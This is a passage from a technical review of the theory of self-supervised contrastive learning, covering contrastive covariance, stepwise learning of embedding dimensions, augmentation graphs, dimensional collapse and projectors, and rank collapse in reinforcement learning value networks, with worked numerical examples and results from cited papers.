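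The contrastive loss is small when the views of each image are close together and different images are far apart. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more the nearest images count than distant ones. The constant $\epsilon$ is 1 in many versions and 0 in some.

Barlow Twins uses no negative pairs. It computes a cross-correlation matrix, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ measures how coordinate $a$ of one view's embedding varies with coordinate $b$ of the other's, and pushes this matrix towards the identity. Ones on the diagonal mean that the two views agree on each coordinate, and zeros elsewhere mean that no coordinate repeats another. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, analysed a simplified version for a network $f$ and $n$ pairs of views $x_i$ and $x_i'$:

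$$L=\|C-I\|^2,\qquad C=\frac1{2n}\sum_i\big(f(x_i)f(x_i')^\top+f(x_i')f(x_i)^\top\big).$$

The original loss also standardises each coordinate over the batch and gives the off-diagonal entries a much smaller weight.

### The contrastive covariance

Tian (2022), in *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization*, showed that a gradient step on InfoNCE, or on any of a family of related losses, is also a step on a simpler quantity. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of $d_i^2-d_{ij}^2$, with a weight $\alpha_{ij}\ge 0$ for each pair of images. Descent on the loss is therefore ascent on the energy

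$$\mathcal E=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,(d_{ij}^2-d_i^2),$$

provided that the weights count as constants during the step. For InfoNCE with $\epsilon=0$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is proportional to $e^{-d_{ij}^2/\tau}$, and the weights for each image sum to one. The images that the network currently finds hardest to tell apart get the most weight.

In a linear network, where $z=Wx$, the energy equals $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(WX_\alpha W^\top)$, with

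$$X_\alpha=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\Big[(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top-(x_i-x_i')(x_i-x_i')^\top\Big].$$

Tian calls $X_\alpha$ the contrastive covariance. It is the spread between images minus the spread between views of the same image. If the rows of $W$ have to be perpendicular unit vectors, maximising the energy is exactly PCA with $X_\alpha$ in place of the input covariance. Unlike a covariance, $X_\alpha$ can have negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions along which two views of one image differ more than the weighted pairs of images do. The energy is higher if the network ignores those directions.

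With equal weights and plenty of data, the matrix becomes simpler still. For centred inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the differences between images have covariance $2\Sigma$. The differences between views have covariance $2\Sigma-2\Gamma$, where

$$\Gamma=\frac1{2n}\sum_i\big(x_ix_i'^\top+x_i'x_i^\top\big).$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $2\Gamma$. If each view is a fixed image plus independent noise, $\Gamma$ is the covariance of the images alone, because the noise in the two views is unrelated. Contrastive learning with equal weights is therefore a form of principal component analysis on what the two views share.

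### What fixed weights and normalisation assume

Real training doesn't force the rows of $W$ to be perpendicular. Without any constraint, the weights would grow for ever. Most contrastive methods rescale each embedding to length one, and Tian shows that, for very small steps, this keeps the sum of squared entries in each weight matrix constant. He therefore fixes that sum at one for every layer of a deep linear network and holds the pair weights fixed. If the largest eigenvalue of $X_\alpha$ is positive, almost all local maxima of the energy are then global, and every weight matrix has rank one. The first layer passes on only the top eigenvector of $X_\alpha$. (The "almost" excludes cases where the product of the later layers has a tie for its largest singular value.)

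A two-layer example shows why the rank falls to one. Suppose $X_\alpha$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and each layer puts a share $p$ of its squared weight on the first direction and the rest on the second. Together, the layers multiply the first direction by $p$ and the second by $1-p$, so the energy is $\tfrac12\big(4p^2+(1-p)^2\big)$. This equals 2 when $p=1$ but only 0.625 when $p=0.5$, so splitting the weight equally loses most of the energy. The theorem thus gives PCA with a single component, and all embeddings lie on one line.

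Contrastive networks in practice keep many more dimensions than this, and the fixed weights are one likely reason for the discrepancy. For four images at the corners $(\pm2,\pm1)$, with equal weights and no differences between views, the contrastive covariance for each image has eigenvalues of 10.7 along the first direction and 2.7 along the second. A network that keeps only the first direction gives normalised embeddings of $+1$ and $-1$, so two images that differ only along the second direction get the same embedding. At $\tau=0.5$, InfoNCE then puts 96% of each image's weight on the other image with the same embedding. This changes the eigenvalues to 0.57 and 3.9, so the second direction now has the larger one.

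Tian notes that changing weights can alter the eigenvectors and eigenvalues in this way, but leaves how the weights and network evolve together to future work. His experiments suggest that the changing weights matter. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an 18-layer network reached 87.9% accuracy in linear probing when trained with InfoNCE, and 73.6% when trained with a quadratic loss, which is apparently the constant-weight case.

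The theorem also accounts for normalisation only partially. It includes the effect on the size of the weights, but computes the energy from unnormalised embeddings, since normalising them would make the network nonlinear. Even without the constant-weight problem, the rank-one result is about linear networks, and Tian finds that two-layer ReLU networks can settle at higher rank.

### Learning one embedding dimension at a time

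For a linear network $f(x)=Wx$, the simplified Barlow Twins loss depends on the data only through $\Gamma$:

$$L=\|W\Gamma W^\top-I\|^2 .$$

Simon and colleagues first solve the case where the starting weights already line up with eigenvectors of $\Gamma$. If the network multiplies the direction with eigenvalue $\gamma$ by a singular value $s$, that direction adds $(1-\gamma s^2)^2$ to the loss, and gradient descent gives

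$$\frac{ds}{dt}=4\gamma s\,(1-\gamma s^2).$$

A singular value with $\gamma>0$ grows until it reaches $\gamma^{-1/2}$. If $\gamma$ is negative it shrinks to zero, and if $\gamma$ is zero it stays where it started. The quantity $\lambda=\gamma s^2$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the cross-correlation matrix $C$, and it follows a sigmoid, since $d\lambda/dt=8\gamma\lambda(1-\lambda)$. From a small starting value $s(0)$, it is half grown at about

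$$t=\frac{-\ln\!\big(s(0)^2\gamma\big)}{8\gamma}.$$

With $s(0)=0.01$, a direction with $\gamma=1$ reaches this point at time 1.15 and a direction with $\gamma=0.25$ at time 5.3. When the first is at half its final strength, the second has reached 0.025% of its own. The loss starts at 2, falls to 1, stays there for some time and then falls to 0.

This resembles the stages in deep linear networks, but here a single weight matrix is enough. Because $W$ appears twice in $C$, each singular value at first grows at a rate proportional to itself.

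The eigenvalues of $\Gamma$ determine which directions the network learns and when, but they can't be recovered from the final cross-correlation matrix. Both directions in the example end with $\lambda=1$, because the network has multiplied the weaker one by 2 and the stronger one by 1. Their embedding variances can still differ, because a direction with total input variance $v$, of which the views share $\gamma$, ends with embedding variance $v/\gamma$. With a view-specific variance of 0.25 in both directions, the embedding variance is 1.25 for the stronger direction and 2 for the weaker one, which the network learns last. PCA on the embeddings would therefore return the components in the reverse of the order in which the network learned them.

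With a two-dimensional embedding, any two eigenvectors of $\Gamma$ with positive eigenvalues can bring the loss to zero, so the loss itself doesn't favour the leading directions. The solutions differ in the size of their weights. For directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, the squared weights sum to $1+4=5$. Replacing the second with a direction of eigenvalue 0.01 raises the sum to $1+100=101$. Simon and colleagues prove that the leading directions always give the smallest sum. Gradient descent from small weights reaches them because each direction at first grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue $\gamma$, so the leading directions fill the available dimensions before the others have grown. Their argument for arbitrary small starting weights is an informal derivation, but it closely matched a simulation with random crops of 500 CIFAR-10 images and a ten-dimensional embedding.

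The same equations cover some nonlinear models. If a model first applies a fixed nonlinear transformation $\phi$ to the input and trains only a linear map after it, the theory holds with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. The necessary quantities can all be computed from the inner products $\phi(x)^\top\phi(y)$, known as a kernel, even when $\phi(x)$ has infinitely many entries. An infinitely wide neural network behaves like such a model, because each weight moves so little during training that the output is effectively linear in the weights. Its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. In that limit, the final embeddings come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that combines the kernel with the list of positive pairs, so training is a form of kernel PCA.

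### Stepwise learning in real networks

A network of ordinary width changes its kernel as it learns, so Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, using the STL-10 image dataset. They trained it with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. VICReg keeps the variance of each embedding coordinate from shrinking and penalises covariance between coordinates. With the initial weights scaled down, the embedding eigenvalues rose from near zero one after another in clear steps under all three methods. The eigenvalues of the hidden representations, which the theory doesn't cover, rose at the same times. Linear-probe accuracy was a few percent lower than with standard settings.

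With standard starting weights and learning rates, the steps were less distinct. The eigenvalues still separated into a low band and a high band, and moved from one to the other during training. In Barlow Twins and VICReg, several eigenvalues seemed to move together. A fourth method, BYOL, which also works without negative pairs, didn't immediately show the pattern.

These experiments support the claim that embeddings gain dimensions in stages, but they are weaker evidence about which dimensions the network learns. The kernel at the start of training predicted the embeddings poorly, so Simon and colleagues used the kernel measured after training. They scored the overlap between the predicted and actual 50-dimensional subspaces on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and the score expected by chance is 0.025.

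| Comparison with the learned embeddings | Barlow Twins | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full theory (kernel and positive pairs) | 0.615 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
| Leading eigenvectors of the kernel alone | 0.510 | 0.450 | 0.481 |

The predictions are far better than chance, but much of the overlap comes from the trained kernel and only about 0.07 to 0.11 from the information about pairs. Because this kernel exists only after training, it also can't be used to predict what the network will learn. The embeddings of different methods overlapped by 0.4 to 0.5, which suggests that the three losses lead to partly similar solutions.

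### When an autoencoder would choose differently

If the two views were identical, $\Gamma$ would equal the input covariance, and a linear network would learn the same directions as an autoencoder. The two methods differ because of how training alters the views. In *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021) compared contrastive learning with autoencoders on data that consist of a signal in a few directions plus independent noise in each input coordinate. Their contrastive loss uses constant pair weights and adds a penalty that keeps the learned directions different. They make the two views by randomly assigning each coordinate to one view and setting it to zero in the other.

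Suppose the first two inputs both carry a signal of variance 1, each with its own noise of variance 0.5, and a third input is pure noise of variance 4. The input covariance is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1&0\\1&1.5&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 4 and belongs to the noisy third input, so an autoencoder with one hidden unit keeps only noise. The signal direction, in which the first two inputs rise together, has eigenvalue 2.5. With masking, no coordinate appears in both views, so the diagonal of $\Gamma$ is zero. The only nonzero entries are the two that link the first and second inputs, and both equal 1 up to a scale factor. The leading eigenvector is now the signal direction, and the third input has eigenvalue zero.

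Ji and colleagues prove that this difference persists in high dimensions. When the noise is strong and uneven across coordinates, the autoencoder's error in recovering the signal subspace stays above a fixed fraction of the largest possible error, however many samples it gets. The contrastive error is at most of order

$$\frac{r^{3/2}\log d}{d}+\sqrt{\frac{dr}{n}}$$

for $r$ signal directions, $d$ inputs and $n$ samples. The first term is the cost of masking, which removes the signal's own diagonal entries along with the noise. Masking the autoencoder's inputs in the same way doesn't help, because it still reconstructs one view at a time. In the example, masking doubles the diagonal relative to the other entries, and the third input wins by 8 to 4.

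The result requires uneven noise and a signal spread over many coordinates. Equal noise in every coordinate would add the same amount to every eigenvalue, and with enough data the autoencoder would find the right directions. If the useful information were in the third input alone, masking would destroy it, while the autoencoder would keep it. Contrastive learning has the advantage when the views differ in irrelevant information but share the useful information, so the designer has to choose alterations that produce such views.

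### The augmentation graph

The analyses so far assume a linear model, at least after a fixed transformation. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) asked what the best embedding would be if the network could compute any function. They described the data as a graph whose nodes are all possible views of all possible images. The weight $w_{xx'}$ of the edge between two views is the probability that they are drawn as a positive pair, and $w_x$ is the total weight of the edges at $x$. The normalised adjacency matrix $\bar A$ has entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}$.

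The best approximation of $\bar A$ by a matrix $FF^\top$, where $F$ has $k$ columns, uses its $k$ leading eigenvectors. If the row of $F$ for view $x$ is $\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$, expanding the squared error gives, up to a constant,

$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair and $x^-$ is an independent view. This is the spectral contrastive loss. It resembles the SimCLR loss but squares the similarities of negative pairs instead of taking exponentials. Tsiolis (2023), in *Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation*, surveys other popular contrastive losses whose best solutions also approximate a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs.

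For example, a dataset could contain two views of dogs and two of cats, all equally common. Given one view in a positive pair, the other is either view of the same class with probability 0.45 each, or either view of the other class with probability 0.05 each. Then $\bar A$ has eigenvalues 1, 0.8, 0 and 0. The first eigenvector has the same value for all views, so it carries no information. The second is positive for dogs and negative for cats, so a two-dimensional embedding separates the classes. Unlike Barlow Twins, the spectral loss keeps the eigenvalues, so the average of $f(x)f(x)^\top$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8 at the optimum.

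HaoChen and colleagues use this picture to bound the error of linear probes. If the embedding dimension $k$ is at least twice the number of classes, the error is at most about $\alpha/\rho^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the best possible classifier misclassifies a view, and $\rho$ measures how hard it is to cut the graph into $k/2$ groups without breaking many positive pairs. The bound is therefore small when the graph has few links between classes and many within them.

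### Why the loss alone cannot choose

Now suppose that the four views come from four different images and that no view pairs with a view of another image. Then $\bar A$ is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and every pair of perpendicular directions is equally good. One optimal embedding separates dogs from cats. Another groups the first dog with the first cat and the second dog with the second cat, so a linear probe on it can do no better than chance at telling dogs from cats.

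Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that realistic data are close to this case. They prove that when views of different images never coincide and the embedding has few dimensions relative to the number of images, some embedding with the lowest possible loss is nearly useless for a given balanced two-class task. To prove this, they take a good embedding and shuffle which image gets which vector. This scrambles the classes but doesn't raise the loss, because views of the same image still match and different images stay apart. Simon and colleagues, describing this objection, write that the optimal embeddings of HaoChen and colleagues are usually "highly degenerate".

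To estimate how often views of different images coincide, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 images from one CIFAR-10 class a given view came from. It was right for more than 99.5% of new views. One of their lemmas implies that, given this accuracy, an embedding with far fewer than 5,000 dimensions would have all its leading eigenvalues within about 0.01 of 1, so the loss could hardly be used to rank them.

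HaoChen and colleagues have a partial reply, because their theorem concerns all images that could occur, many of which are nearly alike. They accept that a graph built from the training images alone would be nearly empty. A test on 5,000 images therefore can't show that the full graph is disconnected. But a finite training sample leaves out most of the links in the full graph, so the network has to treat similar images similarly without training on those links. Whether it does depends on its architecture and training.

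An artificial dataset illustrates this dependence. Each input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and its label depends only on the first few values. A view is a copy of the input with all the other values multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1. The signs still identify the input, so views of different inputs never coincide.

| Embedding | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
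| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained nonlinear network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear network has the highest loss of the five and almost the best accuracy. Its accuracy follows from a result of Saunshi and colleagues that, when embeddings are linear in fixed features, the spectral loss ranks directions by the share of their variance that remains after averaging over views. This share is 1 for the values that determine the label. For the others, the random factor has mean $\tfrac12$ and mean square $\tfrac13$, so the share is $\tfrac14\div\tfrac13=\tfrac34$. A linear network can therefore rank the label-determining values above the others, whereas an unrestricted network can recover the signs and make every function of the input equally stable.

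This ranking differs from the one that Barlow Twins uses. In the next table, the view-specific part of the variance is independent between views.

| Direction | Total variance (autoencoder) | Shared variance (simplified Barlow Twins) | Shared fraction (linear spectral loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With a two-dimensional representation, an autoencoder trained on the views keeps directions A and C, while the two self-supervised losses, Barlow Twins and the spectral loss, keep A and B. With only one dimension, Barlow Twins trained from small weights keeps A and the spectral loss keeps B. So even in the linear case, the "principal components" depend on the loss as well as the data.

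Saunshi and colleagues found the same dependence on architecture in real networks. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image so that views of different images never coincided. Two architectures with few built-in assumptions about images, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but their accuracy fell almost to chance. The ResNet did not use the added pixels and still classified well. All measurements used unseen images, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference.

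Later theory has tried to account for the network's inductive biases. In Simon and colleagues' linear and kernel models, a bias toward small weights selects the leading eigenvectors from the many solutions with zero loss. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others, so an embedding can work with far fewer dimensions than there are clusters in the data. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the sampled pairs fail a diversity condition, more data doesn't help, and the contrastive loss recovers the underlying geometry only if the model's structure rules out the other solutions.

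## How embeddings lose dimensions during training

The simplest joint-embedding loss is the squared distance between the embeddings of two views, with no negative pairs to prevent complete collapse. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with this loss, and its embeddings collapsed to a single point. They then rescaled each embedding coordinate to have variance one within each batch, which prevents collapse to a single point. The embeddings now differed from one another, but their coordinates were almost perfectly correlated, a failure that Hua and colleagues named dimensional collapse. In a third version, they also removed the correlations.

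| Treatment of the 128 coordinates | Standard deviation | Average correlation strength | Training loss | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.4% |
| Variance set to one | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.9% |
| Variance set to one, correlations removed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.4% |

If every pair of coordinates had a correlation of exactly 0.99, the participation ratio of the 128-dimensional embedding would be 1.02. The training loss gives no warning of this, since the worst representation has the lowest loss. (The first network still beats the 10% expected from guessing because the probe uses the representation, not the collapsed embedding.)

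SimCLR uses negative pairs to push the embeddings of different images apart, but Jing and colleagues found empty directions in its ImageNet embeddings too. Embeddings can be far apart on a line or a plane, so pushing them apart doesn't force a network to use every dimension. Jing and colleagues derived two causes of the collapse in linear networks.

### Directions where views differ more than images

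The first cause needs only one weight matrix, $z=Wx$, trained with InfoNCE on embeddings of any length. For very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1,$$

$$\Sigma_0=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_1=\sum_i(1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^\top .$$

Here $X$ is the matrix that Tian later called the contrastive covariance. $\Sigma_0$ measures the spread between images, and $\Sigma_1$ measures the spread between views. If the pair weights $\alpha_{ij}$ stayed constant, the solution would be $W(t)=W(0)\,e^{Xt}$, so the weights along an eigenvector of $X$ with eigenvalue $s$ would change by a factor of $e^{st}$.

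Suppose the spread between images is 1 in each of two directions, while the spread between views is 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The eigenvalues of $X$ are then 0.5 and −0.5. By time 4, the weights along the first direction have grown 7.4-fold, and those along the second have shrunk to 14% of their starting size. The embedding variance depends on the square of the weights, so the ratio of the two variances has changed by a factor of almost 3,000. Jing and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation where they added noise to eight of 16 inputs. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of the weight matrix vanished.

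The amount of noise needed for collapse depends on how the views are generated. If $x_i$ is the original image and only $x_i'$ contains noise, the noise adds to $\Sigma_1$ but not to $\Sigma_0$, and enough noise makes an eigenvalue of $X$ negative. If both views contain independent noise and the pair weights are equal, $X$ is on average proportional to the covariance of the noise-free images, as explained earlier, so it has no negative eigenvalues however strong the noise is. Collapse then requires pair weights that favour nearby images, as InfoNCE's do once the embeddings have spread out. For nonlinear networks, Jing and colleagues expect what counts as "strong" augmentation to depend on more complicated properties of the data and on the network's capacity.

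### Alignment between layers

The second cause can operate even when every eigenvalue of $X$ is positive, but it requires at least two layers. If $z=W_2W_1x$, the two matrices change according to

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top W_2W_1X,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=W_2W_1XW_1^\top .$$

$W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ therefore change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. As the weights grow, this difference becomes small compared with the matrices, so they become nearly equal. The eigenvectors of $W_1W_1^\top$ are the output directions of the first layer, and those of $W_2^\top W_2$ are the input directions of the second. Each output direction of the first layer then feeds a single input direction of the second, and the two have the same singular value.

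The argument works best for directions that grow. It is weaker for directions whose weights stay near their starting size, which are the ones that matter for collapse, because the constant difference isn't small compared with those weights. In a simulation with two 16-by-16 matrices, Jing and colleagues did find that the directions of the two layers matched after training. They chose starting matrices with distinct singular values, because directions with equal singular values can mix freely. With random starting weights, they expect only groups of directions to match.

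Once the layers have aligned, each direction evolves separately. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be its singular values in the two layers, and let its strength $s=v^\top Xv$ be the value of $X$ along the input direction $v$. Then

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=s\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=s\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2 .$$

If both start at the same value $\sigma_0$, they stay equal, and each grows in proportion to its own cube:

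$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=s\,\sigma^3,\qquad \sigma^2(t)=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{1-2s\sigma_0^2t}.$$

The square $\sigma^2$ is also the factor by which the two layers together multiply the direction. Suppose $X$ is fixed and two directions have strengths 1 and 0.2. The first diverges at time $1/(2\sigma_0^2)$. At that moment the denominator for the second is $1-0.2=0.8$, so its square has grown by only 25%. In a network with one layer, the weaker direction would fall behind much more slowly, growing 2.5-fold by the time the stronger one had grown 100-fold. Extra layers widen the gap, and the same calculation for three layers gives the weaker direction a growth of 18%. In simulations by Jing and colleagues, deeper networks likewise lost more dimensions, with or without ReLU units between the layers, and a linear network with one layer lost none.

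In real training $X$ isn't fixed, so no singular value diverges. Once the stronger direction separates the images well, separating them further barely lowers the InfoNCE loss, the pair weights shrink and growth slows. The changing pair weights can also let a weak direction catch up, as in the earlier example with four images. In the simulations where $X$ could change, only the lowest few of the 16 singular values stayed far below the others. These simulations used neither momentum nor weight decay, so weight decay can't explain that gap. But no ImageNet experiment separates the two causes, and it is unknown how much each contributes to SimCLR's empty dimensions.

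### Why a projector protects the representation

Collapsed embeddings would matter little if the representation stayed intact. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet with and without a projector and compared the spectra of the 2,048-dimensional representation, which collapsed only without a projector. They then varied what they placed between the representation and the loss.

| Between representation and loss | Linear-probe accuracy |
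|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% |
| Orthogonal matrix (rotations only) | 52.2% |
| Trainable diagonal matrix | 60.2% |
| Trainable linear projector | 61.1% |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3% |
| Fixed low-rank diagonal matrix (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Two-layer nonlinear projector | 66.5% |

The equations for aligned layers suggest one way a projector can help. Suppose a direction has negative strength, so that the loss falls when the embedding varies less along it. The squares $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ then shrink at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If the encoder starts at $\sigma_1=1$ and the projector at $\sigma_2=0.5$, the projector's value approaches zero while the encoder's approaches $\sqrt{1-0.25}\approx0.87$. The direction disappears from the embedding but remains in the representation. Without a projector, the encoder's value would approach zero.

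This protection depends on the projector having the smaller starting weights, and it applies only to the first cause of collapse. Under the second cause, a weak direction falls behind in both layers. Jing and colleagues state that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector, the kind that works best, prevents collapse.

"Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning" draws two practical conclusions from alignment for linear projectors. The encoder's last layer turns to match the projector anyway, so the projector needs no rotation of its own and can be diagonal. The projector also tends towards low rank during training, so it can have low rank from the start. The simplest such matrix has ones for the first $d_0$ diagonal entries and zeros for the rest. DirectCLR uses this matrix, which amounts to applying the loss only to the first $d_0$ coordinates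 of the representation. Too little information reaches the encoder if $d_0$ is very small, and the method becomes SimCLR without a projector if $d_0$ is 2,048.

The ignored coordinates are still useful. A linear probe on only the first $d_0$ coordinates reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the whole representation. Jing and colleagues attribute this to the residual connection in the last block of ResNet-50, which adds the block's input to its output. The gradient reaches every coordinate of that input as it passes back through the block, so all of them are trained, and the residual connection then copies them into the representation. The last block therefore acts as a nonlinear projector, so DirectCLR doesn't remove the need for one. The choice of coordinates also has to stay the same throughout training. With a new random subset at every step, accuracy fell to 43.0%.

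If the layer next to the loss is the one that collapses, adding a projector should move the collapse out of the encoder. Manna, Mandal and colleagues tested this in a September 2026 preprint, *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, by plotting the spectra of the last two encoder layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Without a projector, the last encoder layer clearly collapsed on all three datasets, while the spectrum of the layer before it was almost the same with and without a projector. In networks with a projector, the low values appeared in the projector's last layer. The results are plotted as curves, with no numerical rank for each layer, but the pattern is consistent across the datasets.

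Manna and colleagues also proved that if the input to a linear last layer varies in every direction, only the layer's weight matrix can cause an exact loss of dimensions. They found channels with weights close to zero in the last encoder layer of networks without a projector. They added a penalty that keeps the rows of this layer's weight matrix perpendicular and of length one. If the near-zero weights were the main reason the projector helps, the penalty should provide most of the same benefit.

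| SimCLR variant | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No projector | 84.5% | 52.8% |
| No projector, with the penalty | 85.1% | 53.1% |
| DirectCLR | 85.2% | 53.2% |
| With projector | 86.1% | 56.3% |

These figures are accuracies of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images. The penalty raised the low end of the spectrum but closed little of the accuracy gap between the networks with and without a projector: 0.6 of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of 3.5 points on CIFAR-100. The projector must therefore do more than preserve the rank of the encoder's last layer. DirectCLR also gained far less here than the 11 points it gained on ImageNet.

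Manna and colleagues attribute the variance in DirectCLR's ignored coordinates to weights that keep their random starting values, while Jing and colleagues point to the trained values that arrive through the residual connection. Both explanations can be true of the same coordinate, because the block adds the output of those weights to the residual values. But random weights alone would hardly explain why the ignored coordinates raised probe accuracy by almost 15 points.

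### Falling rank in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. Many methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below one that reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning fits this function to targets of the form

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a'),$$

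where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $Q_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier copy of the same network. Training a network on targets that come partly from its own predictions is called bootstrapping.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that such networks lose feature dimensions as training continues. They measure rank as the smallest number of singular values of the last hidden layer's feature matrix that together make up 99% of the total. This gives 3 for the box example, compared with 1.95 for Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. When they trained agents on a fixed set of recorded Atari play, only 20 to 100 of 512 dimensions remained in use by this measure. The agents' performance usually fell as the rank fell.

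Several control experiments suggested that bootstrapping caused the collapse. The rank still collapsed when the recorded dataset was four times as large, and when the researchers restarted the network from new random weights before each round of fitting. It did not collapse when the targets were the total rewards the agent had received, or when the network was trained directly on the correct values for a small maze. When the agent collected its own data, more gradient steps per action made the collapse start earlier.

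Kumar and colleagues give two theoretical explanations, both for simplified models. In the first, each round of fitting slightly smooths the values. After $k$ rounds, the rewards have been multiplied by the matrix $M_k=I+S+S^2+\dots+S^{k-1}$, where $S$ combines this smoothing with the discount and the transitions between states. If $S$ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, those of $M_k$ are both 1 after one round, 1.9 and 1.5 after two, and 10 and 2 in the limit. The eigenvalues become less even, though in this example their ratio never exceeds 5. The matrix also describes only how rewards become values, whereas the experiments found a fall in the rank of the hidden features.

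The second explanation covers the features of a deep linear network, where large singular values grow faster than small ones. Near the end of training, the targets are almost equal to the network's previous outputs. Keeping the old weights would therefore give almost no error, and a solution with slightly lower rank would give only a little more. Kumar and colleagues assume that gradient descent behaves as if the loss contained a penalty on rank. Under that assumption, training reaches the lower-rank solution in every round, so the rank keeps falling.

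### Does low rank cause poor performance?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the lost rank mattered by adding a penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest singular values of the features. When agents trained on recorded data, the penalty improved DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, it improved another agent, Rainbow, by a median of 20.6% but made DQN 11.5% worse. Kumar and colleagues write that the penalty treats a symptom, and because it changes more than the rank, the gains don't prove that low rank caused the poor performance.

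A much larger set of experiments, reported in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), weakened the case for a link between rank and performance. Among agents that used the same algorithm and differed only in a few settings, higher rank went with better performance. The relationship disappeared and almost reversed when the comparison included more kinds of models and a wider range of settings. Changing the activation function or adding a contrastive loss could raise the rank without improving the agent.

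Gulcehre and colleagues also found that rank falls for different reasons at different times. Early in training, the network learns simple behaviour that needs few dimensions, and its rank is very low. The rank rises as the network learns more complex behaviour, and in some runs it falls again later, along with performance. A low rank could therefore mean that the network has just started to learn or that it is failing. They concluded that bootstrapping alone is not enough to explain the collapse.

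More recent work usually discusses falling rank as part of plasticity loss, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. *Plasticine* (2025), a software library for comparing remedies, includes Kumar and colleagues' rank among its standard measures but describes the full mechanisms of plasticity loss as unclear. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) found that the effective rank of a network trained on several Atari games at once declined as its performance collapsed. This is another association and doesn't show which came first. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns the rank of a different matrix, the loss's second derivatives. It proves a limit on that rank when an agent's actions become nearly deterministic, but the result doesn't directly describe the agent's features.

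In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate falling rank from another symptom, value estimates that grow without limit. They trained simulated robots using a value network called a critic, and stopped any run in which the critic's loss or value estimates exploded. On a task called HalfCheetah, with 16 updates per action, the critic's rank collapsed and more than three quarters of its units became dormant (almost inactive). The robot still kept improving through 60,000 steps, and neither the loss nor the value estimates exploded in any run. Low rank is therefore not enough to stop learning or make the values diverge.

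The collapse may still have hurt performance. Periodically resetting the critic raised the final score in all six paired comparisons, though a reset changes much more than rank. One HalfCheetah run that continued to 200,000 steps ended below half its best score, and its value estimates had grown by then.

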